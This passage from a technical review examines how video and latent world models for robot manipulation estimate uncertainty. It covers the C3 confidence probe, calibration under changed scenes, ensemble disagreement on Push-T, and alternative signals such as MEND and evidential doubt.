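Putting the network's prediction $\hat{v}$ into the same formula gives its estimate of the clean video, $\hat{x}$. Since both calculations start from the same $x_t$, subtracting one from the other leaves

$$|\hat{x}-x^*| = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;|\hat{v}-v^*|.$$

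Liu and colleagues derive the conversion in this form. The video error is within $\varepsilon$ exactly when the velocity error is within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so the software can label every number after one pass through the network. Mei and colleagues use a version for a single denoising step, from $t$ to $t-1$. If $b$ stands for $1-\bar\alpha$, their multiplier is

$$\left|\sqrt{b_t\,\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\sqrt{b_{t-1}\,\bar\alpha_t}\right|.$$

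When that step goes directly to the clean video, $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 1 and $b_{t-1}$ is 0. The multiplier is then $\sqrt{b_t}$, so the two versions are the same.

The same velocity threshold can correspond to very different errors in the video. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a velocity error of 0.5 corresponds to a video error of 0.45 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.19, but only 0.05 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.99. Mei and colleagues evaluate C3 at velocity thresholds from 0.1 to 1, so these thresholds can't be read directly as differences in the finished grid.

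Because of the shortcut, the training labels also omit errors that build up during generation. The conversion is exact when the network makes one prediction from a real video with noise added. But when the network generates a new video, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

Liu and colleagues found signs of the problem when they compared their probe's confidences with the errors in fully generated videos. The probe was noticeably overconfident near the threshold they mainly used to define a correct prediction. Part of this overconfidence may come from their test, which kept the confidences fixed while changing that threshold. Mei and colleagues also measured calibration on fully generated videos, so their results include accumulated errors.

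### Separating the probe from the video model

Training adjusts a network's parameters using the gradient of its loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. C3 has one loss for the video and another for the confidence. A stop-gradient prevents the confidence loss from changing the video model. Without it, training could in principle lower the confidence loss by making the video's errors easier to predict instead of smaller.

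Removing the stop-gradient changed the ECE by only about 0.005 and the MCE by only about 0.003. Mei and colleagues kept the stop-gradient because it saves computation.

Adding the probe did not make the videos worse. SSIM was 0.76 with the probe and 0.75 without it, PSNR was 18.6 versus 18.4, and LPIPS was 0.28 for both. A stop-gradient prevents the confidence loss from improving the video model, so these small gains probably reflect chance differences between training runs.

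Liu and colleagues separated the two networks completely by freezing a video model of about 2.33 billion parameters and training only a probe of about 8.2 million. A laboratory with access to a video model's internal features could therefore add confidence estimates without retraining the model.

### What the calibration proof guarantees

In Proposition 1, Mei and colleagues state that C3's confidence is calibrated if the probe's parameters converge to an optimal solution. The proof relies on the proper scoring rules used in training, whose expected value has a single minimum at the true probability. If $Y$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, a probe that reaches this minimum satisfies

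$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{q}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{q}] = \hat{q}.$$

This equation holds even when the probe receives poor information. If $Z$ stands for everything it receives, its best output is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]$, and the average outcome among all cases with the same output equals that output. A probe that received nothing useful would still satisfy the proposition, but it would behave like the monitor that always reports the base rate, and its heat map would be one flat colour.

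The convergence condition is harder to satisfy than it may sound. The proof cites results about Adam, a common training algorithm, to support the claim that convergence is guaranteed under "relatively weak conditions". For neural networks, such results generally show that training approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss, but that point need not be the best one. The probe also learns from a limited set of recordings and may pick up chance patterns in them. The proposition gives a good reason for choosing the loss, but only a test on new recordings can show whether a particular probe came close to the optimum.

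### Reading the heat map

Mei and colleagues display the confidences by mapping them to colours, decoding the result from the latent grid into a heat map for each frame, and laying the heat maps over the generated video. Blue marks areas where the model is confident that its prediction is accurate, green marks areas where it is confident that its prediction is inaccurate, and red marks areas where it is unsure whether its prediction is accurate.

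High uncertainty in these pictures means a confidence near 0.5, shown in red, rather than a low confidence. A confidence of 0.02 is shown in green because it means the prediction is almost certainly outside the threshold. An operator who looked only for red areas could therefore miss the parts of the video that the model rates as almost certainly wrong. The same problem affects any alarm built from the heat map, because average confidence and average closeness to 0.5 can rank two videos in opposite orders.

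The colours also depend on the threshold. In one Bridge clip with a strict threshold, the background was red and the moving arm was green. The model was uncertain about the background because it was nearly right, so its errors lay close to the threshold and could fall on either side. The arm's generated motion was far enough from the real motion for the model to be confident that it was wrong. Mei and colleagues made most of their heat maps with a looser threshold of 0.5 or 0.6.

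The examples include a carrot that appears from nowhere in the gripper and a plush toy that changes shape and colour after the robot grasps it. In a DROID clip, most of the arm starts outside the view of the two side cameras, and the generated arm is blurry when it moves into view. The heat map marks all of these areas as uncertain, but a few chosen clips are not enough to measure how often it misses errors or marks correct areas as uncertain.

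### Calibration in familiar scenes

For the main test, Mei and colleagues generated videos for 110 trajectories from the Bridge test set and compared them with the real recordings. They sorted the confidences into 20 bins. For the continuous version, they averaged the calibration errors over ten thresholds, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.

All three versions had low ECE and about the same MCE. The small differences in ECE fit a trade-off in which the fixed-scale model is less flexible but slightly better calibrated at its one threshold. The reliability diagrams for the continuous version showed that its predictions in the middle of the confidence range were right more often than their confidences implied.

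C3 was also trained on a subset of DROID that included both successful and failed attempts, with the images from three cameras stacked into one frame. On 83 test trajectories, its confidence was off by about 7 percentage points on average (ECE 0.0728) and by about 17 in the worst confidence bin (MCE 0.174).

Averaging over thresholds makes these figures harder to interpret. Most generated patches have small errors, so at a loose threshold nearly every prediction is right, and the model can be well calibrated simply by giving confidences close to 1. Good results at loose thresholds can therefore hide poorer ones at stricter thresholds. Each of the 110 clips also supplies thousands of numbers whose errors are related, so the sample contains much less independent evidence than the total count suggests.

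### How well confidence picks out the errors

Mei and colleagues also tested whether confidence fell as the error grew. They used Shepherd's Pi, a rank correlation that leaves out extreme cases. A value of −1 would mean that confidence always fell as the error grew, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

On Bridge, the correlation was −0.373 for the fixed-scale version and −0.172 for the continuous version. On DROID, it was −0.149. Squaring the Bridge values suggests that confidence accounts for roughly 14% and 3% of the variation in the ranking of errors. Both Bridge correlations were statistically significant at the 99% level, but with so many numbers per clip, even weak correlations easily reach that level.

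The relationship is weak partly because the probe predicts whether an error crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, predictions with errors of 0.01 and 0.3 both count as correct, so the probe isn't trained to rank one above the other.

The multi-class version's confidence at first correlated positively with error, so it tended to be higher where the error was larger. Mei and colleagues explain that the bins for large errors had too few training examples, because most patches had small errors. When they looked only at errors up to 0.2, the correlation was −0.130. They chose this limit after seeing the problem, and it excludes the large errors that an operator most needs to find.

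Liu and colleagues found a stronger relationship with their version of the probe. They used simulated recordings of a two-armed robot performing 50 tasks, and they assigned one confidence value to each patch instead of one to every number in the patch. The rank correlation between risk (1 minus confidence) and error was 0.54 for patches, 0.59 for frames and about 0.60 for tasks. The robots, video models and units of measurement all differ from those in C3, so these results do not show that either probe is better.

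The probe was much better than chance at finding areas with large errors, but an engineer could not rely on the exact outline of a region highlighted on the heat map. Its AUROC for picking out the 5% of patches with the largest errors was 0.76. The 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk included only about 22% of those worst patches, compared with 5% for a random choice.

Although this ranking was rough, Liu and colleagues used it to decide which tasks needed more training data, within a total budget of 40% of the available recordings. They compared this approach with several reward and progress models, which score whole videos or frames. The video model trained on data chosen by confidence did best on seven of nine quality measures.

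### Design choices that affected calibration

The choice of proper scoring rule for training the probe hardly affects C3's calibration. When Mei and colleagues trained the continuous version once with the Brier score and once with cross-entropy, the ECE differed by only about 0.0003 and the MCE by about 0.006. This is expected in theory because both losses are lowest at the true probability.

Switching to diffusion forcing had a much larger effect. This technique gives each frame its own noise level, so the model can finish early frames and use them to generate later ones. The ECE rose to about 0.33 and the MCE to about 0.55, and the model became strongly underconfident. An ECE of 0.33 would arise if, for example, a model reported 60% confidence for predictions that were right 93% of the time. Mei and colleagues suspect that repeatedly reusing earlier frames lowers the model's reported confidence,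 but they did not test this.

This result matters for longer videos, which models often generate piece by piece. Mei and colleagues also warn that a model with a short history may lose track of uncertain areas. If the green object that appeared in the gripper is still there when the model starts the next piece, the model receives it as part of its input picture. If the earlier frames are gone, nothing in that picture shows that the object was a hallucination.

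### Comparison with an ensemble

Mei and colleagues compared C3 with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36 with the error. An approximate ensemble, which estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several predictions, had a correlation of 0.42. A score based on raw noise had a correlation of −0.01, so it gave almost no indication of where the video was wrong.

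The signs differ because C3 reports confidence, which should fall as errors grow, while an ensemble reports disagreement, which should rise. The ensemble's correlation was slightly stronger in magnitude, but the ensemble takes more computation because it needs several predictions for each clip and C3 needs only one. The ensemble's disagreement is also not a probability, so an engineer would have to calibrate it on past cases before using it to weigh the harm of a failure against the effort of a check. For someone who only wants to rank clips and has enough computing power, the ensemble was the better choice in this comparison.

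## What C3 does under changed backgrounds, lighting, clutter, targets and grippers

C3's calibration scores on Bridge and DROID come from clips that resemble its training recordings. To test C3 in less familiar scenes, Mei and colleagues set up a real WidowX 250 arm in a toy kitchen and changed the scene along five axes. They recorded ten trajectories per axis, fifty in all.

### How the experiment worked

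For each trajectory, a camera filmed the real arm moving through the changed scene. The researchers then gave the video model the first frame and the arm's recorded motions. The model generated the rest of the video, along with a confidence for every number in its latent grid, and the researchers compared the result with the real recording.

The first frame given to the model already shows the change. If there is a towel on the gripper, the model starts from an image that includes the towel and predicts how that scene will move. The comparison also doesn't depend on whether the arm completed its task.

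The five changes were new background objects, coloured lamps, extra clutter, new or rearranged target objects, and a towel or plush toy on the gripper. Mei and colleagues made these scenes noticeably different from Bridge, but they did not grade the changes by severity. Bridge's toy kitchens already hold assorted objects, so extra clutter may be a milder change than a coloured lamp. Any difference in results between the five changes would partly reflect how large the researchers made each one.

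### Where the model's confidence fell

The model became uncertain as the arm approached a skeleton in the background. A motionless object is easy to predict even if it is unfamiliar, because the model only has to copy it from one frame to the next. Predicting what happens when the arm gets close is much harder. High confidence in the early frames would therefore be correct, but an operator might get no warning that the kitchen had changed until the arm was near the skeleton.

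Unfamiliar lighting caused a more general failure, in which the generated video got worse over time and the uncertainty grew with it. Liu and colleagues compared the timing of predicted risk and actual error, using their own version of the probe on recordings similar to its training data. The correlation between the two over time peaked at 0.60 with almost no delay, so the risk tended to rise in the same frames as the errors.

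Under extreme lighting, C3's video model changed the colours of the scene back towards those in Bridge. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a similar error in a world model they trained on 200 simulated tasks. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the model's encoder and decoder might put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data instead. They call this perceptual hallucination, and it happens before the model predicts any motion.

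The recolouring in C3 may instead come from the network that generates the later frames, because the video got worse over time. An engineer could check this by passing one frame of the red-lit kitchen through the encoder and decoder without predicting anything. If the decoded frame still showed the red light, the encoder would not be the cause.

C3 compares each generated number with the encoder's version of the real video. If the encoder turned red light into white, a generated kitchen in white light would count as correct.

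The heat map marked the recoloured areas red, which means a confidence near 0.5. That confidence would be well calibrated if about half of the numbers there were within the error threshold. If nearly all of them were outside it, the confidence should have been close to zero and the areas green. So a red area can be in the right place even if its confidence is too high.

In the cluttered scenes, the video model failed to predict how the arm and objects would interact, and the heat map marked these interactions as uncertain. Contact is hard to predict even in a familiar kitchen, and each extra object adds another possible collision.

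Mei and colleagues say least about the new target objects, but their clips from familiar scenes give some idea of what to expect. Bridge contains both rigid and soft objects, so the model often has high uncertainty about how an object will respond when the gripper closes on it, and the heat map turns red around the object. The inside of a cabinet also turns red when the arm opens the door, because the first frame did not show the contents. An operator therefore could not conclude from red areas like these that an object was new.

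With a towel or plush toy on the gripper, the arm moved much as before, but the video model became uncertain about the arm's motion and hallucinated parts of the video. A change in appearance was therefore enough to disrupt the model's predictions of movement. The heat map again marked the affected areas.

These clips are good evidence that C3's confidence can fall in the right places in an unfamiliar scene. However, the researchers discuss only a handful of the fifty trajectories this way and use the others only in a calibration test.

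### One reliability diagram for all five axes

Mei and colleagues plotted a single reliability diagram for the changed scenes and reported "only a very small drop in calibration" compared with familiar ones. The size of the drop is unclear. The paper's next sentence gives an ECE of 0.0998 and an MCE of 0.171 without specifying which scenes they describe. Its position suggests the changed scenes, but it also refers back to an earlier section, as if the numbers came from the familiar scenes. In the first version of the paper, that section discusses heat maps and contains neither number. The revised version repeats the sentence in an appendix.

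The text gives only one pair of numbers, so a reader can't calculate the drop. The ECE in the changed scenes was 0.0998 if the numbers describe those scenes, or slightly higher if they describe the familiar ones, since the researchers report a small drop. The model's confidence in the changed scenes was therefore off by about 10 percentage points on average, or a little more. That is respectable, given that C3's ECE on familiar DROID clips was 0.073.

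This result is also purely empirical, because C3's theoretical guarantee does not cover unfamiliar scenes. Mei and colleagues note that calibration in such scenes depends on how diverse the training data are. A laboratory with a different kitchen or stronger lamps would have to measure its own calibration error.

### How pooling can hide a badly calibrated axis

The diagram combines all five axes, so overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another. In this invented example, each axis contributes the same number of predictions, and the model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80.

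| Axis | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.16 |
| Lighting | 0.80 | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| Clutter | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Target object | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| End-effector | 0.80 | 0.92 | +0.12 |
| All five together | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The pooled diagram would show perfect calibration, even though the calibration gap averages 0.112 when each type of change is measured separately. Under the changed lighting, 42% of the predictions would be wrong, about twice as many as expected from their confidence.

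Pooling can only hide calibration error in this way. It can't add any. If $w_k$ is the share of predictions from axis $k$, and all the calculations use the same bins, then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le \sum_k w_k\,\text{ECE}_k.$$

When the five axes are pooled, positive and negative gaps in the same bin offset each other before the formula takes the absolute value, whereas calculating ECE separately for each axis keeps their gaps apart. If 0.0998 is the pooled ECE for the changed scenes, the average ECE of the five axes was at least 0.0998, and the worst axis's ECE could have been much higher.

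Separate results for each kind of change can expose such problems. *VLAConf* (2026) reports them for a method that estimates whether a robot policy will complete its task. For one of the policies, a VLA model called π0.5, the log loss of the confidence was high under semantic and lighting changes even though the robot usually succeeded. A few failures at very high confidence probably caused this, despite Platt scaling on examples from each changed test suite.

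An average calibration error can easily be low despite failures of this kind. Suppose a robot succeeds in 97 attempts at 99% confidence and fails in three at 99.9%. The ECE is only 0.02, but the log loss is 0.22, and the three failures account for more than 90% of that loss.

### How still areas can dominate the average

Most of a kitchen does not move while a robot lifts a pot. Suppose that 90% of the numbers in the latent grid describe the still background, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.97. The other 10% describe the arm and the pot, with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of only 0.40. The ECE is

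$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048.$$

The model is badly overconfident about the part of the picture that matters for the task, even though this looks like good calibration. The MCE would show the gap of 0.30 in this example because the two regions fall in different bins. It might not if the background also contained many predictions at 0.70 confidence, most of them correct.

An engineer could avoid this problem by calculating the ECE separately for different parts of the picture. Liu and colleagues suggest judging the quality of generated videos in a similar way, scoring the arm, the objects it handles, the areas of contact and the still background separately.

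### How much evidence fifty trajectories provide

A clip of 20 frames contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 latent numbers, so ten such clips contain 819,200. These amount to far fewer independent tests, because a model that misplaces the gripper in one frame will probably misplace it in the next.

Statisticians have a simple correction for observations that come in groups. If there are $n$ observations in groups of $m$, and any two in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

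$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With a correlation of 0.1, the 819,200 numbers are worth only about 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 20.

If 100 independent observations were spread evenly over 20 bins, with five in each, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.14 by chance alone. At the same correlation, all fifty trajectories would be equivalent to about 500 independent observations, and the average ECE would fall to about 0.06. These figures are only illustrations, because the real correlation in C3's errors is unknown. But a very small change in the pooled ECE could easily be noise, and a separate ECE for each axis would be even less certain.

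Resampling whole trajectories would give a realistic margin of error for the ECE. This means drawing fifty trajectories at random from the original fifty, allowing repeats, recalculating the ECE, and doing this thousands of times. The spread of the results would show how much the ECE depends on which trajectories the researchers happened to record. Liu and colleagues similarly resampled whole tasks, keeping related patches together, when they compared versions of their probe. Mei and colleagues give no such margin for the changed scenes.

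### Whether C3 can detect an unfamiliar scene

On their project page, Mei and colleagues say C3 enables "effective out-of-distribution detection". Their experiment shows that the heat map can mark errors in clips from scenes they had deliberately changed. An operator, however, doesn't know in advance whether a clip's scene is unfamiliar and needs the system to determine that.

To test this, the researchers would need to reduce the confidences in each clip to a single score, choose an alarm level, and count how many changed scenes set off the alarm and how many familiar scenes did so by mistake. They report no alarm level, no false-alarm rate, no AUROC for separating changed scenes from familiar ones, and no separate results for each axis.

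A fair test would also need recordings of the same toy kitchen without the changes, because all fifty reported trajectories come from changed scenes. The researchers could compare them with the 110 clips from the Bridge test set, but any difference in scores between the two groups might be due to a different kitchen or camera position.

There is an indirect argument that C3 should be able to detect the changes. The generated videos were worse in the changed scenes, and a perfectly calibrated model that makes more errors has to lower its average confidence. However, C3 is only approximately calibrated, and its average confidence can differ from its accuracy by as much as the ECE:

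$$|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}| \le \text{ECE}.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when the scene changes, while the ECE rises from 0.07 to 0.10. Average confidence could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.97 in the familiar scene, and from 0.65 to 0.85 in the changed one. These ranges overlap, so average confidence might not fall. With these calibration errors, accuracy would have to drop by more than 17 percentage points to guarantee that average confidence falls.

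Movement also makes detection harder. C3's heat maps often turn red around a moving arm even in familiar scenes, and the red deepens as the generated video diverges from the real one. A clip with a lot of movement in a familiar kitchen could therefore get a lower average confidence than a clip with little movement in a changed kitchen.

Hansen and Wang had this problem with three other uncertainty signals, which all rose when there was more movement in the scene. They divided each signal by the typical change in the model's latent representation from one time step to the next, to measure uncertainty relative to movement. A detector based on C3's average confidence would probably need a similar correction.

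Ten trajectories per axis would also leave a wide margin of error around any detection rate. An alarm that detects 74% of changed scenes on average would detect all ten about 5% of the time.

### The closest later test

No later study appears to have repeated the five-axis experiment. Liu and colleagues came closest. They took a video model trained on recordings of real robots and had it predict simulated ones, with new tasks, new scenes and a different robot. But they trained both the model and the probe on thousands of recordings from the new setting before testing them. Their results therefore show how well a probe works after training on a new setting, but not how it would perform in a setting it had not been trained on. They also warn that their probe would be difficult to transfer directly to other video models and domains.

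The experiments show that calibration can easily change while the ranking of errors stays much the same. Twelve versions of the probe, trained on the same recordings and tested at the same error thresholds (about 0.05 to 0.29), had ECEs ranging from 0.004 to 0.129.

Most of this difference came from the thresholds they used in training. For probes with the better of two sets of input features, thresholds that matched the typical errors in the training data gave an ECE of 0.004, while hand-picked thresholds from 0.20 to 0.70 gave 0.106. The AUROC for separating right patches from wrong ones barely changed, at 0.82 and 0.81. If a changed kitchen affected C3 similarly, the heat map could still show an operator the worst parts of the video after its percentages had become unreliable.

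## Ensemble disagreement and other uncertainty signals in world models

C3's probe learns from a record of the video model's past errors, but an ensemble doesn't need one. Engineers train several copies of a model, each from different random starting weights and often on a different sample of the recordings, and measure how far apart their predictions are. The training data push the copies towards the same answer only in familiar scenes, so a wide spread suggests that the copies are extrapolating. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and gives the example of Plan2Explore, which rewards a learning agent for going where its models disagree.

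### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Suppose $K$ models predict how far a pot will slide when the gripper pushes it. Model $k$ predicts an average distance $\mu_k$ with a variance $\sigma_k^2$ to allow for randomness. Picking a model at random and drawing a distance from its prediction gives a total variance of

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

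where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the $\mu_k$. The first term is the randomness that the models predict, and the second is their disagreement. If three models all predict 10 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the total is $4+0$. If a towel on the gripper changes their averages to 6, 10 and 14 cm, the total is $4+10.7$, and nearly three quarters of the variance is epistemic.

The second term is only an estimate, because three models that make the same mistake show no disagreement. The first term is missing when a model outputs a single value instead of a distribution, and the second is missing when there is only one model. The uncertainty of a single probabilistic model may therefore reflect randomness as well as unfamiliarity. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the uncertainty of such a model, which predicts a distribution over the next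 compressed camera images, to flag failures of a two-armed robot.

### A test on a slippery floor

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested ensemble disagreement against physical error in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Its world model, DINO-WM, predicts encoded frames instead of generating video. A pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, turns each frame into 256 lists of 384 numbers, and its weights stay fixed during training. A small predictor then estimates the next frame's lists from the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and its planned motion. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors, which is practical at this size but not with large video models.

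A gap between two lists of numbers does not show whether the block is in the wrong place, so another network was trained to estimate the block's position from the lists. The physical error could then be measured in pixels. For scale, the crossbar of the T is 120 pixels long.

In familiar conditions, disagreement was a useful guide to the error of predictions one step ahead. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and its AUROC for picking out the worst quarter of predictions was 0.80. But a robot that plans ahead has to predict many steps, each from the previous prediction. By the fifteenth step, the correlation had fallen to 0.22 and the AUROC to 0.62. Both error and disagreement grew with the number of steps, so when all steps were pooled, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

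Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through. For each change, they ran 200 pairs of rollouts with identical starts and motions, one with the change and one without. The predictors predicted one step ahead from real frames, so their input could include the effects of the change. The table gives the ratio between the changed and unchanged rollouts.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
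|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| 80-pixel shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| New lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse, but the ensemble members disagreed less. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement stayed at its normal level (a ratio of 1.00) at the moment of the shove, as expected, because the shove was impossible to foresee. Two steps later, disagreement had dropped to 0.74 of its normal value, even though the displaced block was in plain view.

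The lighting change raised disagreement by 13%, more than the 7% for the friction change, even though it did not affect the physics. Khan and Šiljak attribute the 4% rise in measured physical error to the network that reads the block's position. This comparison is weaker evidence than the slippery-floor result because the effects of lighting and friction on disagreement were indistinguishable in a smaller check with 30 rollouts.

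### Why the predictors agreed when they were wrong

One possible explanation is that the frozen encoder discards the evidence of a slippery floor. To test this, the researchers gave a small classifier the same three encoded frames that the predictors receive. The classifier distinguished slippery rollouts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder preserved at least some of the evidence.

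They then changed the frames that the predictors received. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one removed all sign of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this lowered the error of the publicly released DINO-WM predictor by 2.5% and raised the error of the three ensemble members by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different rollout had a much larger effect, raising error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictions depended on what the earlier frames showed, but very little on how the block had moved between them.

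The training data could explain this result. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the planned motion almost determine the next frame. Learning to measure the block's speed would therefore improve a predictor's accuracy very little. On the slippery floor, the block keeps sliding after contact, and all three predictors fail in the same way to predict the sliding. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because its predictors would still lack the relevant information. They suggest using predictors that infer properties such as friction from how objects have recently responded. Their account is a better explanation of why disagreement did not rise than of why it fell by a quarter.

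Ensemble disagreement reflects how familiar the input is, so it can respond to a new lamp, which is a covariate shift, and miss a slippery floor, which changes the outcome of a push but barely changes the image. The response to the lamp is correct if the operator wants to detect unusual-looking scenes, but it is a false alarm if the operator wants to detect wrong predictions.

### How far the result extends

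The experiment covers one simulated task and one kind of world model. Lighting was the only purely visual change, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about clutter, new backgrounds or a towel on the gripper. The ensemble had just three members, trained with about 5% of the optimisation steps used for the released model, and disagreement usually shrinks with more training. Comparing paired rollouts reduces this problem, and the released model also ignored the block's motion, but the alarm rates would probably change with better-trained members. The simulation was also deterministic, so the experiment does not show how disagreement behaves when the outcome is partly random.

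Other studies have produced mixed results on whether disagreement tracks error. Khan and Šiljak cite an experiment by Vakalis with five predictors over the same type of frozen encoder. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with error in the encoded features when a trained policy chose the motions, but only 0.027 when the motions were random. They also cite Berger and colleagues, who found that long rollouts in another type of world model drifted towards familiar states. Disagreement then shrank even as the rollouts moved further from what would really happen.

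*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports more encouraging results with five networks that predict a robot's low-dimensional state, such as its measured motion. Their disagreement closely followed the trend of prediction error over long rollouts, and a policy trained to avoid high-disagreement transitions performed better. But error and disagreement both tend to grow with time, so matching trends are a fairly easy test to pass. A harder test would check whether rollouts with more disagreement have larger errors than other rollouts at the same step.

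### Waiting for the next frame

A robot can also compare its prediction with what the camera records a moment later. Khan and Šiljak measured this observed error in the encoder's feature space. It rose 2.08-fold on the slippery floor, 1.30-fold after the friction change and 5.08-fold at the moment of the shove. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 85% of the 80-pixel shoves, while ensemble disagreement detected 6%.

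The drawback of observed error is that it is available only after the robot has acted. If a pot slips, the error can help the robot stop before its next movement, but it cannot prevent the slip. A planner choosing between imagined movements has no observed error for any of them, and engineers who use a video model in place of a real robot never get one. A large observed error also does not reveal its cause, because a familiar but random event can produce as large an error as an unfamiliar one.

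### Signals from a single world model

Hansen and Wang developed three signals that are available before the next frame arrives and need only one model. The first, the round-trip residual, measures whether a predicted latent $\hat z$ survives being turned into a picture and back:

$$u_r = \|\hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\|.$$

If the decoder produces something the encoder does not represent well, such as a garbled maze, the two latents will differ. The second signal, flow instability, measures how much the model's estimate of the finished frame changes during the later denoising steps. The third measures the spread among predictions that start from different random noise.

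After correction for the amount of movement, all three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the quality of the generated rollout, across 9,000 sequences of 24 frames from 200 familiar tasks. This is much stronger than the later-step correlations on Push-T. However, the tasks are very different, so part of the correlation may come from some tasks being harder than others, rather than from the signals distinguishing good predictions from bad ones within a task.

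Hansen and Wang attribute hallucinations to gaps in the training data. Their model's average round-trip residual, corrected for movement, was 3.86 in ten new tasks and fell to 1.00 after further training that included 50 human-played trajectories per task. The original encoder and decoder also reproduced the new scenes poorly, with a PSNR of 17.3 decibels, compared with 38.3 in familiar scenes. A version of the Stable Diffusion encoder, trained on a much wider range of pictures, scored 32.4 on the new scenes and 33.3 on the familiar ones. C3 also uses a Stable Diffusion encoder, so the encoder is less likely to have caused the recolouring under unusual lamps, although these simulated tasks differ greatly from a red-lit kitchen.

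Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, built a detector that learns what can follow from the current state. They took pairs of successive real frames, encoded them with DINOv2, added noise to the second latent, and trained a network to estimate the direction back to the original. The network never sees the world model's predictions during training. When it later receives a predicted latent $\hat z_{t+1}$, it outputs a correction $s$, and the detector's score is

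$$D = \|s(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t)\|^2.$$

A large correction suggests that the predicted state could not have followed from the current state $z_t$. The size of the correction in each patch also shows where the error is.

In two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, MEND separated the half of the predictions with the larger errors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.801 and 0.691, respectively. A baseline that fitted one bell-shaped distribution to valid states scored 0.648 and 0.631. MEND located the faulty patches with an average precision of 0.712 and 0.874, where guessing would score 0.50. Moving the predictions in the direction of the correction reduced their error by 6.4% and 3.0%.

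Alrasheed and colleagues contrast MEND with C3's supervised probe. MEND needs no labels of right and wrong predictions for training, and it works directly on the predicted latent, so the same score can guide a correction. The practical difference is smaller than this contrast suggests. C3's labels come automatically from comparing predictions with recordings, while MEND uses a set of known correct predictions to put its score on a standard scale, and the resulting score is not a probability.

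MEND can miss a wrong prediction if the predicted state is reachable, such as when the robot moves left but the model predicts the result of moving right. A separate detector for this error tried to infer the action from the states before and after it, but its AUROC was 0.490, no better than guessing. The tests also used the same environments as the training data, so they do not show how the score would change in a new kitchen.

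Another approach estimates how much experience supports a prediction. A model may have seen a scene and an action many times but never together, and it can still give a sharp prediction for the pair. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the network outputs a total amount of evidence $S$ for each predicted step, and the doubt about that step is

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S},$$

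where $W$ is a fixed constant. If $W$ is 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1%, while evidence of 2 gives 50%. An extra term in the training loss reduces the evidence wherever the recordings do not support it.

The method multiplies the trust in successive imagined steps because each step depends on all the earlier ones. If each of ten steps has a trust of 0.9, the combined trust after the tenth is only 0.35. In one experiment, an alarm based on doubt went off before each of 20 falls. An alarm based on the prediction's entropy, a standard measure of its spread, missed all of them. In a separate navigation test, an agent that acted on the trust estimate reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

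### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

Predictions usually become less reliable the further ahead they reach. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan et al., 2026) introduces HAUWM, a method that builds this pattern into training. An ensemble of probabilistic models learns from videos without recorded actions and predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future. An additional loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. After further training for control, the model outperformed existing methods on simulated tasks from MetaWorld, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk.

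Better control is not direct evidence of better uncertainty estimates. Any signal that grows with the prediction horizon will correlate with error, because error generally grows with the horizon too. The Push-T experiment showed that even a step counter does this. To help an operator, a signal must also distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones at the same horizon, such as ten steps.

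*Intercepting the Future* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide how far ahead to predict. Its system, AHEAD, draws several futures from a world model and measures the spread among them at each step. It stops at the first step where the spread exceeds the 90th percentile of the training values, or after ten steps. It therefore predicts further ahead during smooth motion than during the chaotic motion after a collision. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the futures all come from the same model, so a mistake common to all of them will not stop the rollout.

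### Uncertainty about a whole generated video

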